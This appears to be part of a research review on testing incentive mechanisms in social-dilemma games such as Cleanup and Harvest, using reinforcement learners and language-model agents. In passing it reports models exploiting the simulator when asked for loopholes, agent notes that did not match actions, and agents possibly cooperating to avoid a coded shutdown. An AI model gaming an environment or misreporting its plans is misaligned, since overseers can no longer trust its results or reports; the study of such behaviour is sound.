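Testers can still use the scenarios to answer a narrower question about incentives. They could train one group in Cleanup under a mechanism and another without it, freeze both, and place each with three bots that never clean. If the first group does better, the habits it learned from the incentives have persisted with unfamiliar partners and after the incentives stopped. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the group might have kept cleaning if the mechanism had still been running.

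The usual score would also have to change, because it leaves out the background players and would rise if a mechanism only moved reward from them to the tested agents. Such a transfer would show up in the background players' return, which Leibo and colleagues propose as a secondary measure.

Background players could respond to incentives without further learning if they were trained to do so. They could practise under many random payment rules, as Christoffersen and colleagues' agents did with contracts, while observing the current payment. Such players would make a useful Melting Pot scenario for incentives, but neither the 2021 nor the 2022 version includes any.

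Another approach is to let the unfamiliar partners adapt. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) also uses the term "background agents", but for agents that receive the designer's incentives and respond to them. Each has a fixed trait, such as a skill or a preference, that the designer can't see. A tester could keep some traits out of training and use them only in the test.

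### Freezing the mechanism instead

The most suitable test for incentives reverses Melting Pot's approach by freezing the mechanism and letting the recipients learn. Researchers train the mechanism with one set of recipients, stop updating it and discard those recipients. They then train new recipients from scratch under the frozen mechanism until their returns stabilize. For comparison, other new recipients train with no incentives, with a common reward or with incentives set by hand.

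A good result shows that the rule itself leads learners to cooperate. In ordinary training, however, the mechanism can adjust its incentives whenever the recipients' behavior drifts, so a high return may depend on these constant adjustments.

Guresti and colleagues ran this test with IQ-Flow, the mechanism that learns from recorded play, in two-player Cleanup on the 7×7 map. New learners under the frozen mechanism improved much faster than learners given a common reward and reached a higher return. This is some of the best evidence for a learned mechanism, because the incentives could no longer adapt to the players.

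This is still evidence about a small change, because the two new recipients used the same kind of learning algorithm on the same map as the original two. The change may have been even smaller if the frozen mechanism came from a training run that regularly reset the recipients, since it would already have been trained with many recipients that were just starting to learn the game.

The comparison also makes the mechanism look faster than it is, because the new recipients' learning curve leaves out the episodes used to train the mechanism. Common reward is a weak baseline. The experiment doesn't include a frozen version of Incentive Designer or a hand-set payment, so it doesn't show that a learned rule was necessary.

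Several changes would make the test more demanding. It is best to make them one at a time at first, so that a failure has a clear cause:

- **Another learning algorithm.** IQ-Flow should also work with recipients that learn by a different method or at a different speed, since it doesn't model their learning. LIO and Incentive Designer, which do, would face a harder test.
- **Recipients with selfish habits.** Agents that have already learned to race for apples may hardly ever try cleaning, which gives a payment for it little chance to work.
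- **Swapped places.** IQ-Flow paid player 1 for cleaning and learned not to pay player 2 for harvesting. Exchanging their starting positions would show whether the rule follows the work or only the player's number.
- **More players.** A network built to read two players' actions can't simply accept seven. The researcher has to plan for this before training, for example by paying for types of action as Incentive Designer does.
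- **A new map.** The 10×10 map changes the size of the image as well as how fast apples grow, so a failure there could have several causes. Moving the river and the orchard within the 7×7 grid is a cleaner first step.
- **Players outside the mechanism's reach.** A tester could add a few of Melting Pot's free-riding bots to a group of new learners. The bots would ignore the payments and eat apples that the learners had worked for, so the payments might have to be larger to keep anyone cleaning.

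The tester should also repeat the test with several separately trained mechanisms. Running ten groups of new recipients under one frozen mechanism shows how reliable that mechanism is, but gives little evidence of how often the training method produces a good one. Running three groups under each of five mechanisms would take 15 recipient runs and measure both.

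## Replacing the learners with language models

The recipients in the tests so far are reinforcement learners, which begin without knowing what an apple or a river is for. Language models can read the rules of a game, reason about them and write down a plan. A tester needs to know how they behave without an incentive before adding one. If they already cooperate, the tester may credit the mechanism with cooperation it did not cause. If they don't, the tester needs to know why, because an incentive can give a player who understands the game a motive to cooperate, but a player who has misread the game may need an explanation instead.

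### Early models often misread the game

In 2024, the main problem for language models seemed to be misunderstanding. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a text game with three versions of the same commons dilemma. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but die out if fewer than 5 tons are left.

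If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and double to 100, so the group can keep fishing indefinitely. If each catches 12 tons, 40 remain and double to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents take everything.

The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Many of the other models exhausted it in the first month. Piatti and colleagues think most failures happened because the agents couldn't work out the long-term effects of a catch. Agents sustained the resource for longer when the prompt spelled out what would happen if everyone took the same amount, which supports this explanation. Newer models do better but still fail often. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests a variant where agents make their own rules. In one setting, it reports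 that runs lasted between 2.8 and 10.8 rounds on average, depending on the model.

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón et al., 2024) tested agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Melting Pot's version of Harvest. The models struggled to interpret a map drawn in symbols, so the researchers replaced it with sentences giving the coordinates of each apple, tree and player. Agents told to be cooperative earned less than agents told to be selfish, and agents given neither instruction earned the most.

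The cooperative agents apparently took cooperation to mean not attacking anyone, although the only way to protect a tree from a greedy player is to zap that player out of the game for a few steps. The word "cooperative" changed how the agents treated each other but hardly changed how they harvested. They moved towards the last apple on a tree about equally often whatever their instructions.

The Concordia contest, also held in 2024, used text scenarios such as haggling over fruit and organising a strike. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that 25 teams submitted agents, all running on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five were significantly better than the organisers' baseline agent. The agents as a group did worst in scenarios that required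 persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so overfitting may explain some of the weakness. Because every agent used the same small model, the results are weak evidence of how stronger models would perform.

### Games with hidden rules

Guo and colleagues tested much stronger models in OpenSocialJax, the October 2026 suite. Its two games keep the dilemmas of Cleanup and Harvest but hide some of the rules and change them between episodes.

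In the Cleanup version, waste comes in five colours, and each step in lightening dark waste and then clearing it needs a different tool. A player makes a tool by picking up two parts in order, from four kinds. Seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs work, and there are 57,657,600 ways to assign the seven effects to pairs, so no model could have memorised the right answer in training.

In the Harvest version, an apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness, and players have to find out at which stage each colour is worth most. The prompt does explain the dilemma itself, including how regrowth depends on the apples left nearby and that a patch eaten bare stays bare for the rest of the trial. An apple that nobody eats eventually rots, but its tree then grows a new one, so only eating can exhaust the orchard.

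Each of the eight models played in teams of five copies of itself, with three random seeds per game. A seed fixes the map and hidden rules for an episode of five trials, each lasting up to 400 steps. At every step, the software sends each agent a text map of its surroundings, a record of what it has discovered, summaries of earlier trials and its own notes. After a trial, the agent condenses its notes into a short list of lessons for the next one. The agents cannot talk to one another.

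The prompt also tells each agent that only the apples it eats count towards its score, so an agent that free-rides is doing what the prompt asks. The results therefore show what happens when several capable agents each pursue an individual goal, not that the models are selfish by disposition.

### Fewer agents do the cleaning

Knowing the rules helped the agents at first. They spent 15 to 33 per cent of their steps testing tools in the first trial of Cleanup, and at most 11 per cent in later trials. The table shows the average step at which a team ate its first apple, and how the amount of cleaning changed between the second and fifth trials.

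| Model | First apple, trial 1 | First apple, trials 2 to 5 | Change in total cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157 | 47 | Slightly less |
| GPT-6-Sol | 145 | 74 | Clearly less |
| GPT-6-Luna | 142 | 94 | Clearly less |
| Gemma 4 31B | 170 | 75 | Steady |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 237 | 153 | Slightly less |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 209 | 179 | Clearly less |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 299 | 188 | Clearly less |
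| Qwen3.5-4B | 390 | 257 | More |

For several models, returns peaked in the second trial and then declined, although the agents had forgotten nothing. In almost every team, cleaning became concentrated in fewer agents. This seems to have been a sensible division of labour for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4, whose teams kept up both their cleaning and their returns. The four models that cleaned noticeably less also earned less, which suggests free-riding.

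The agents' notes show how it developed. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent finished the second trial with 39 apples "without firing or entering the river", while a teammate running on the same model cleared 49 tiles and ate nothing. The first agent concluded that it could rely on the others' cleaning. In a GPT-6-Sol team, an agent that had cleared no waste increased its harvest from 12 apples to 44, and a teammate resolved to let the others "handle most cleaning while I harvest".

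This conclusion is often correct for a single agent, but it causes problems when several agents in a team reach it together. Guo and colleagues suggest that some agents also misjudged the cause of their success. An agent sees only its own apples, so after a good trial it may credit its harvesting and overlook how much the harvest depended on cleaning.

### Restraint that did not last

In Harvest, the teams exhausted the orchard and so failed in all 120 trials (eight models, three seeds per model and five trials per seed).

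The strongest model here does not fit GovSim's explanation that agents can't foresee the damage. In the first trial, a Claude Opus 5.5 agent saw a patch die by step 64 and wrote itself the rule "Never take the last 3 of a patch." Leaving three apples was also the best policy in the patch calculation for the ordinary version of Harvest. Claude's teams kept their orchards alive much longer than the other teams did, and longest in the second trial.

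From the third trial on, almost all the agents gave up on restraint, concluding that it wasn't worthwhile because others stripped the patches anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were copies of the same model and had been drawing similar conclusions about restraint, but the prompt didn't mention this and the agents had no way to ask. Each agent recognized what the group should do but expected the others not to do it. An incentive might fix this kind of failure if it gave agents a reason to expect restraint from one another.

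Returns alone would overstate Claude's restraint. Its agents earned 13.5 points per trial, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. Dividing by the average value of an apple gives about 16 apples per Claude agent and 13 or 14 for every other model. Most of Claude's lead came from choosing better apples. It ate 72 per cent of its apples at their most valuable stage, while the other models managed between 35 and 52 per cent. The other models had usually discovered about as many of the apple values as Claude had, but they ate too early to profit from them.

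### One cooperator among four others

Guo and colleagues also ran mixed teams with one agent each from Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash. In Cleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude noticed one of the free-riders but kept cleaning, writing that "D never cleans" and that its own "best role is clearing" the light waste. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

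One willing agent could not do the same for the orchard. The mixed team exhausted it as quickly as the weaker models' own teams did, and Claude's return fell to the others' level. Claude's agents soon wrote that "apples held back mostly go to others" and stopped leaving apples to regrow. In one episode, Claude's agent tried zapping the greediest player, which sends that player away for a while, but one or two hits did not stop the player.

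In Cleanup, an agent that cleans the river helps apples grow even if nobody else cleans, but one agent's restraint in Harvest does little unless the others also hold back, because an apple left on a tree helps only until another player eats it. An incentive for Cleanup may therefore need to keep only a few agents cleaning, while one for Harvest probably has to reach nearly everyone.

### How much the set-up matters

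Each model has only three seeds because one episode of Cleanup takes 10,000 model calls (five agents, 400 steps, five trials). By the rough formula given earlier for the number of runs, three runs per model reliably detect only differences of about 2.3 standard deviations or more. The collapse of every orchard is therefore well supported, and Claude's lead in Harvest probably is too, but the order of the models in the middle is not. The mixed-team results come from three episodes per game with a single line-up.

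The models also ran with different reasoning settings. DeepSeek played with its reasoning mode off because its reasoning tended to run too long, and Qwen3.5-4B had a limit on how long its reasoning could run. These settings may partly explain a poor result for either model.

The software gave each agent a record of what each tool did to each kind of waste, when and where the agent last saw each of the others, and what every available move would lead to. An agent that had to keep these records itself might do worse, so the tests may overstate how well the models would cope without this help. But the help makes free-riding easier to interpret, because an agent that had this information and still free-rode was probably not just confused. The text maps help in a similar way. Agents don't have to recognise apples in an image, so errors in recognising them aren't confused with failures to cooperate.

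The ban on communication, by contrast, makes the dilemma harder. In GovSim, discussion reduced overuse of the resource by 21 per cent, and most of what the agents said was negotiation. Claude's agents in Harvest might have kept to their rule if they could have agreed on it. Some researchers want the harder version. *Theory of Scene* (2026), for example, removes both the discussion and the hint about everyone taking the same amount from GovSim. But many real agents will be able to exchange messages, and a mechanism that only improves on the results of silent agents may add nothing beyond what conversation would achieve.

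### Reasoning compared with trial and error

Reinforcement learners and language models can both end up free-riding, but the language models did so with much less practice. Perolat and colleagues' learners needed about 900 episodes before they exhausted the map's resources. The language models could harvest competently from the start and exhausted the orchard in the first trial. An OpenSocialJax episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, while the SocialJax learners trained for 300 million steps.

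A reinforcement learner changes its behaviour only after its own rewards change, whereas a language model can also change its behaviour because of something it sees or reads. For example, the GPT-6-Sol agents stopped cleaning after watching others clean. When Mosquera and colleagues told agents that a player called Pedro was selfish, the two agents with no assigned personality aimed 86 per cent of their attacks at him.

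LIO depended on its recipients discovering the paid behaviour through random actions, whereas language models choose what to test and stop when they think they know enough. They could try a paid action as soon as they read about the payment. They could also notice when a payment no longer covers the action's cost, which the underpaid lever-puller in LIO's experiment failed to do.

Language models that reason more do not reliably cooperate more. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models free-rode more than other models in a public goods game with punishment.

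An agent's notes are also imperfect evidence of why it acts. After the second trial of one episode, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent wrote a plan to make a tool quickly, clear a particular strip of waste and reach the orchard by the middle of the third trial, but it cleared no waste in that trial. A tester should treat the notes as a source of hypotheses to check against what the agent did.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

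Some models have the opposite problem and cooperate when there is no reason to. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a simpler text game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps their remaining units. Otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

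If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) units on average, which is 36 at a risk of 10 per cent and 4 at 90 per cent. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when *p* is above one half.

Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, even though each unit given was lost. Several could correctly identify which strategy earned more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed. The researchers then placed each model with five scripted partners that gave nothing. The pool could reach at most 40, so the best response was to give nothing too, but no model did so consistently.

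The standard prompt probably encouraged this. It called the pool a "climate account", never stated the player's goal and contained two hints at an equal split. Plainer wording made little difference. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk, but with that instruction only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk. OpenSocialJax stated each agent's goal clearly and provided five trials of feedback, which may explain why free-riding appeared there so quickly.

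These were mostly small, cheap models in a game with no map, so the result may not hold for the strongest models. It is still a useful warning for incentive tests, because agents that cooperate under a payment may be responding to the payment or following a habit triggered by the prompt. Huynh and colleagues could tell the two apart because they included cases where agents could not gain by cooperating.

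### Programs instead of players

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, which requires far fewer model calls than asking it for every move. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a model writes a short Python program that all ten players run, then revises it three times using feedback on its performance. The feedback contains either the average reward alone or the average reward plus efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a short definition of each. The table gives the group's reward per step, averaged over three runs.

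| Game | Model | First attempt | After reward only | After reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

The social measures made a difference mainly in Cleanup. A low reward there can mean that too few players are cleaning, so no apples grow, or that too many are, since each shot subtracts 1 from the reward. Too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality, so the model can use these measures to work out whether more or fewer players should clean. With the social measures, Gemini's programs sent more cleaners to the river when it was dirtier. With reward alone, one program allowed only four of the ten players ever to clean.

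The explanation is plausible, but three runs are too few to establish the size of the effect. Gemini's scores in Cleanup ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the social measures. The programs outscored the simple reinforcement learner in the same study by a large margin, but the comparison isn't fair because they have access to the whole map and ready-made path-finding. When the researcher asked a model to look for loopholes, it wrote programs that exploited the simulator itself.

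In Gallego's follow-up to this study, where a coding agent redesigns the whole process, all four Cleanup runs that aimed to help the worst-off player produced an explicit fairness rule, and none of the four that aimed at efficiency did. In three of the runs that produced a rule, it was a rota. For example, a rota for ten players could divide an episode into ten blocks of 100 steps and add each player's number to the block's number. The player cleans during that block if dividing the sum by ten leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2. Three players then clean in each block, and each player cleans in three blocks per episode.

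Such a rota works only because every player runs the same code. Gallego points out that this turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem, since no player can decide to skip its turn. His results show that language models can design good cooperation, but not that separate agents, each working for a different owner, would stick to it.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept that conflict by letting players run different programs. Three small models wrote 9,216 strategies for three simple repeated games, half with instructions to favour the group and half with instructions to favour themselves. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned higher rewards, but did not see their programs. The table shows where the population settled. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst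 possible total reward to 100 per cent for the best.

| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Common resource | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

Some small groups consist entirely of cooperators and do so well that others copy them. Groups of 64 almost never consist entirely of cooperators, and selfish programs in them earn more than the cooperators around them. The simulation assumes that users care only about payoffs and that players see only how many others cooperated in the last round, so it shows which way incentives push users but can't predict how fast real users would respond.

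Unlike the agents it replaces, a finished program does not learn. A payment would therefore change behavior only if the language model had written the program to take payments into account, or if users switched to programs that earn more under the new payments.

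## Testing incentive schemes on language-model agents

In the most direct test, a learned mechanism such as LIO would reward language-model agents in Cleanup or Harvest. Searches of preprints posted since mid-2025 found no such experiment, though they may have missed one. *Large Legislative Models* used both games but reversed the roles, with a language model setting the incentives and reinforcement learners receiving them.

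The existing tests use simpler games, and a person or the agents themselves wrote the incentive rules. These tests give some idea of whether language models respond to incentives, and of what could go wrong if a learned mechanism rewarded them.

### Four mechanisms in one-shot games

*CoopEval* makes the broadest comparison. It combines four kinds of mechanism with four dilemmas, in each of which the players move only once:

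- the prisoner's dilemma
- a three-player public goods game
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from 2 to 5 and both receive the lower one, with 2 added for whoever named it and 2 taken from the other

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each was prompted to maximise its own points. Every combination of models, game and mechanism ran three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

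Without an incentive mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first, which makes those models good subjects for testing incentives.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how each mechanism works. Here two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Two players who cooperate throughout expect 10 each. If one defects and the other then stops cooperating, the defector expects 3 in the first round and 1 in each of four more, or 7.
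- Under reputation, players change partners every round and see what the new partner did in its last three rounds. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Under mediation, a player can hand its move to a mediator whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects for anyone who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player delegates too.
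- Under a contract, players agree to payments that depend on their moves, as in the work of Christoffersen and colleagues. If a defector has to pay the other player more than 1, cooperating is the better choice.

The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, and the players voted on the proposals. The winning mediator plan applied only to players who then delegated to the mediator, while the winning contract took effect only if every player signed it.

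In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
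| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best, with contracts ahead by only slightly more than the spread reported for mediation. Much of mediation's shortfall came from GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest. The difference disappeared once users had abandoned the weaker models.

The average also does not show how contracts divided the gains. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because payments moved points from other players to it. Claude scored 0.56 and was sometimes too generous. Similarly, in Cleanup, a player skilled at writing contracts might get others to clean the river for a very small payment.

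*CoopEval* proves that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, if games are likely enough to continue and, for reputation, if players see the fuller record. Universal defection remains possible too, so the proof doesn't show which outcome real agents will reach. Reputation did worst, partly because the models seemed unsure how to interpret a partner's record. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when the game was likely to end sooner, although a shorter future gives a player less reason to protect its reputation.

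The moves in these games have labels, as in Escape Room, so a contract can name the move to punish. This is much easier than writing a payment rule for Cleanup or Harvest. *CoopEval* leaves sequential dilemmas and gifting to future work.

### Paying before there is anything to share

Unlike one-shot games, Cleanup starts with a long wait, because players must clean a dirty river before anyone can eat. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (ICLR 2026) studies a similar problem, in which groups must make contributions they can't recover before the shared project returns anything.

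The study compared two small models. Qwen2.5-7B, the stronger reasoner, came to free-ride, and its groups never reached the profitable stage. Llama3-8B's groups reached it because the model contributed more readily. Exact numerical promises between the agents helped considerably, while vague appeals helped little. External incentives could be ineffective early on, when resources were scarce.

Results from two models of this size are weak evidence, but the last result has a plausible explanation if incentives must come out of what the group already has. In Cleanup, a player who has eaten no apples has nothing to pay a cleaner with. The published mechanisms mostly avoid this problem, because LIO creates its payments from nothing and a contract can push a player's score below zero. If language-model agents had to pay from a real balance, someone might have to lend the group the funds for its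 first payments.

### Rewards and punishments between agents

Players can also reward and punish one another at their own expense. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model this option in a 15-round public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The software multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

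In the group with sanctions, agents could then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. If all seven agents join this group, each token contributed returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor. Contributing nothing instead of everything therefore saves an agent about 15.4 tokens, but the agent loses 18 if the six others each spend one token punishing it. A small amount of punishment from each agent was thus enough to make free-riding unprofitable.

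The table shows some of the results, averaged over five runs except for o3-mini at high reasoning effort, which had one. The last column is calculated from the contributions and shows what the agents would have earned without punishment, which is 40 plus 0.6 for each token contributed.

| Model | Tokens contributed | Chose the group with sanctions | Payoff per round | Payoff without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
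| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 | 43.2 |

The reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, contributed less than the others, and o1-mini mostly avoided the sanctions and gave little or nothing. Llama contributed as much as people in an earlier experiment, who averaged 18.3 tokens. But people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

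Agents chose their own group, so the results don't show that the sanctions caused the high contributions. A general tendency to cooperate may have led Llama both to join the group with sanctions and to contribute. GPT-4o mini contributed more than GPT-4o even though it spent far less time in that group.

The last two columns show a loss that doesn't appear in the contributions. At high effort, the o3-mini agents contributed 12.6 tokens each but earned less than the 40 they would have had by contributing nothing and punishing nobody. Dawes warned that policing can use up more than the cooperation is worth, and that happened here, though in only one run.

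Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation, and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* reports the same tendency across six games. This explanation does not fit newer models well, since those in *CoopEval* defected even without reasoning. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest a better one in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, based on tests with eight models. Reasoning models withheld help when nothing would reward it and gave it when a good reputation made helping worthwhile, while chat models often helped regardless. Reasoning models are therefore more useful for testing incentives, because their behaviour depends on the payoffs.

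### Imitation and agreed limits

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) studies a shared fishery. The prompt doesn't give agents a payoff formula, so they have to learn from what happens to them and to others. In each round they decide how hard to fish, may give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent, see how well some of the others are doing, and vote on a limit written in ordinary language. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish run out or an agent starves.

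To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed the information about others' success, the vote, or both, in ten runs per condition. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither, 17.6 with imitation alone, and 27.1 with voting alone. The average over all four versions was 21.0, which puts the complete version at about 23 if each had the same number of runs. Letting agents copy successful neighbours therefore seems to have shortened the runs in groups that voted, presumably because the most successful agent in a fishery often takes too much.

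The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while those of the other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, averaged 32.3. The researchers tested punishment mainly by switching it off halfway through runs with simple rule-based agents, whose cooperation then collapsed faster. All the versions with language models kept punishment, so the comparison above can't show what it contributed.

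In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, language models wrote their own laws for GovSim's fishery as short Python programs. These laws could fine an agent for overfishing, move resources between agents or expel an agent, and the simulation enforced those that passed a vote. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the models drafted laws that would have saved the group but voted them down.

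The agents in *CoopEval* accepted most of their winning contracts, but those contracts usually left every player better off, which a law that expels a member can't do. The experiments with LIO and Incentive Designer do not test whether agents would accept a scheme, because the recipients of the incentives have no vote.

### Reputation as a payment

Reputation worked poorly in *CoopEval* but much better in the study by Zhu and colleagues. Their agents played a donation game in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a stranger a larger benefit *b*, and no pair meets twice. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. If the game has no known end, cooperation can last when players value the next round at least *c*/*b* as much as the current one, which is one fifth as much for a donation that costs 1 and is worth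 5.

These messages consistently increased cooperation, and groups learned to exclude persistent defectors. The agents also reflected on their experience after each round. Written judgements may be easier for a language model to use than a list of past moves. This would help explain why the results differ from those in *CoopEval*, although the games differ too.

*Gossip Agents* (October 2026) brings reputation to Harvest. Its players are reinforcement learners, despite what the title might suggest. Each of the ten players keeps an opinion of every other player it has seen. The opinion falls when the other player eats one of the last two apples in view, and rises when that player stands beside such an apple without eating it. Players average their opinions with those of others nearby, or with the whole group. A player's reward at each step is then

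*R* = *r* + β*E*,

where *r* is its reward from apples, *E* is its reputation, between −1 and 1, and β is 1.

Over ten runs, players with this reputation system collected more than 110 apples each. Players without it reached 67 early in training, then fell to about 50 as they learned to strip the map of apples. Sharing opinions more widely increased the harvest further but made it less equal, perhaps because a player with a bad reputation had nowhere to rebuild it.

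Over 1,000 steps, a reputation of only 0.2 adds 200 to a player's reward, almost twice the value of the apples. The harvest figure excludes reputation, so players did collect more apples, but this is little evidence of whether a weaker signal would work. The result also depends on adding reputation directly to players' rewards. A language model that only reads "your reputation is 0.2" has a reason to act on it only if other players treat it differently as a result, or if its instructions tell it to.

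### Delivering the incentive

With a reinforcement learner, an incentive is a number added to its training reward. With a language model, the tester can state the incentive rule in the prompt, add points to a displayed score, or train the model on the incentives, and these are different experiments even if the amounts are the same.

A rule in the prompt can take effect at once, but the rest of the prompt also influences the model. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of them, the payoffs favoured pollution. When the prompt described each role's motives, the four models almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even when given the full payoff table. With the table but no descriptions, two Qwen models reached that outcome in 65 to 90 per cent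 of cases, but the Llama and Mistral models still did not. Although all four models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a tester should still avoid phrases such as "you are a responsible villager", which could have more effect than the payment.

Giving agents points is closer to what LIO does. In OpenSocialJax, each message to an agent begins with the trial, the step and the agent's own score so far, so a tester could add bonuses to that score. Agents in the Harvest version have to discover what apples are worth, so if the prompt didn't explain the bonuses, they might think that a bonus for restraint was a change in an apple's value. The record of discoveries that Guo and colleagues give each agent would be a natural place to note what earned a bonus.

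The prompt also determines how much points influence an agent. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), each model loses 10 credits a round in upkeep, and the software shuts it down permanently if its balance falls below zero. A model with 20 credits is therefore shut down after three rounds without income. An agent that cooperates for credits in such a game may be trying to avoid shutdown, so the same payment could have less effect without that threat.

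Training the model on the payments is the closest equivalent to the original experiments, because it changes the model's learned behavior and the change may last after the payments stop. It is also expensive and requires control of the model's weights, so a designer who wants to influence other people's agents will usually have to rely on prompts and points.

### When recipients can read the rule

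LIO and Incentive Designer assume that a recipient responds gradually to changes in incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma where a player gains 1 by defecting, raising the payment for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.9 still leaves defection more profitable, but it slows the recipient's drift towards defection, and the mechanism can detect that change.

An agent that calculates its payoffs may not react at all until the payment crosses the threshold. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured this in a text game. An agent can answer a question for a reward of 0.35, or pay a cost *k* to uncover a hazard that threatens its partner. If it helps, the team succeeds and the agent receives a share α. Helping therefore pays when

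α > 0.35 + *k*.

At a cost of 0.10, for instance, the share has to be more than 0.45. Each model made 3,015 decisions with a scripted partner, across different costs and shares. The table shows how often three of the models helped when the share was just below, exactly at, or just above the threshold.

| Model | 0.05 below | At the threshold | 0.05 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
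| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | Over 99% |

With recipients like these, most changes to a payment don't change behaviour, so the mechanism gets no signal that it is moving in the right direction. If its objective also penalises payments, it will keep lowering them, as the failed designer in Escape Room did. Above the threshold, it can cut a payment repeatedly without effect until one more small cut stops all the cleaning at once.

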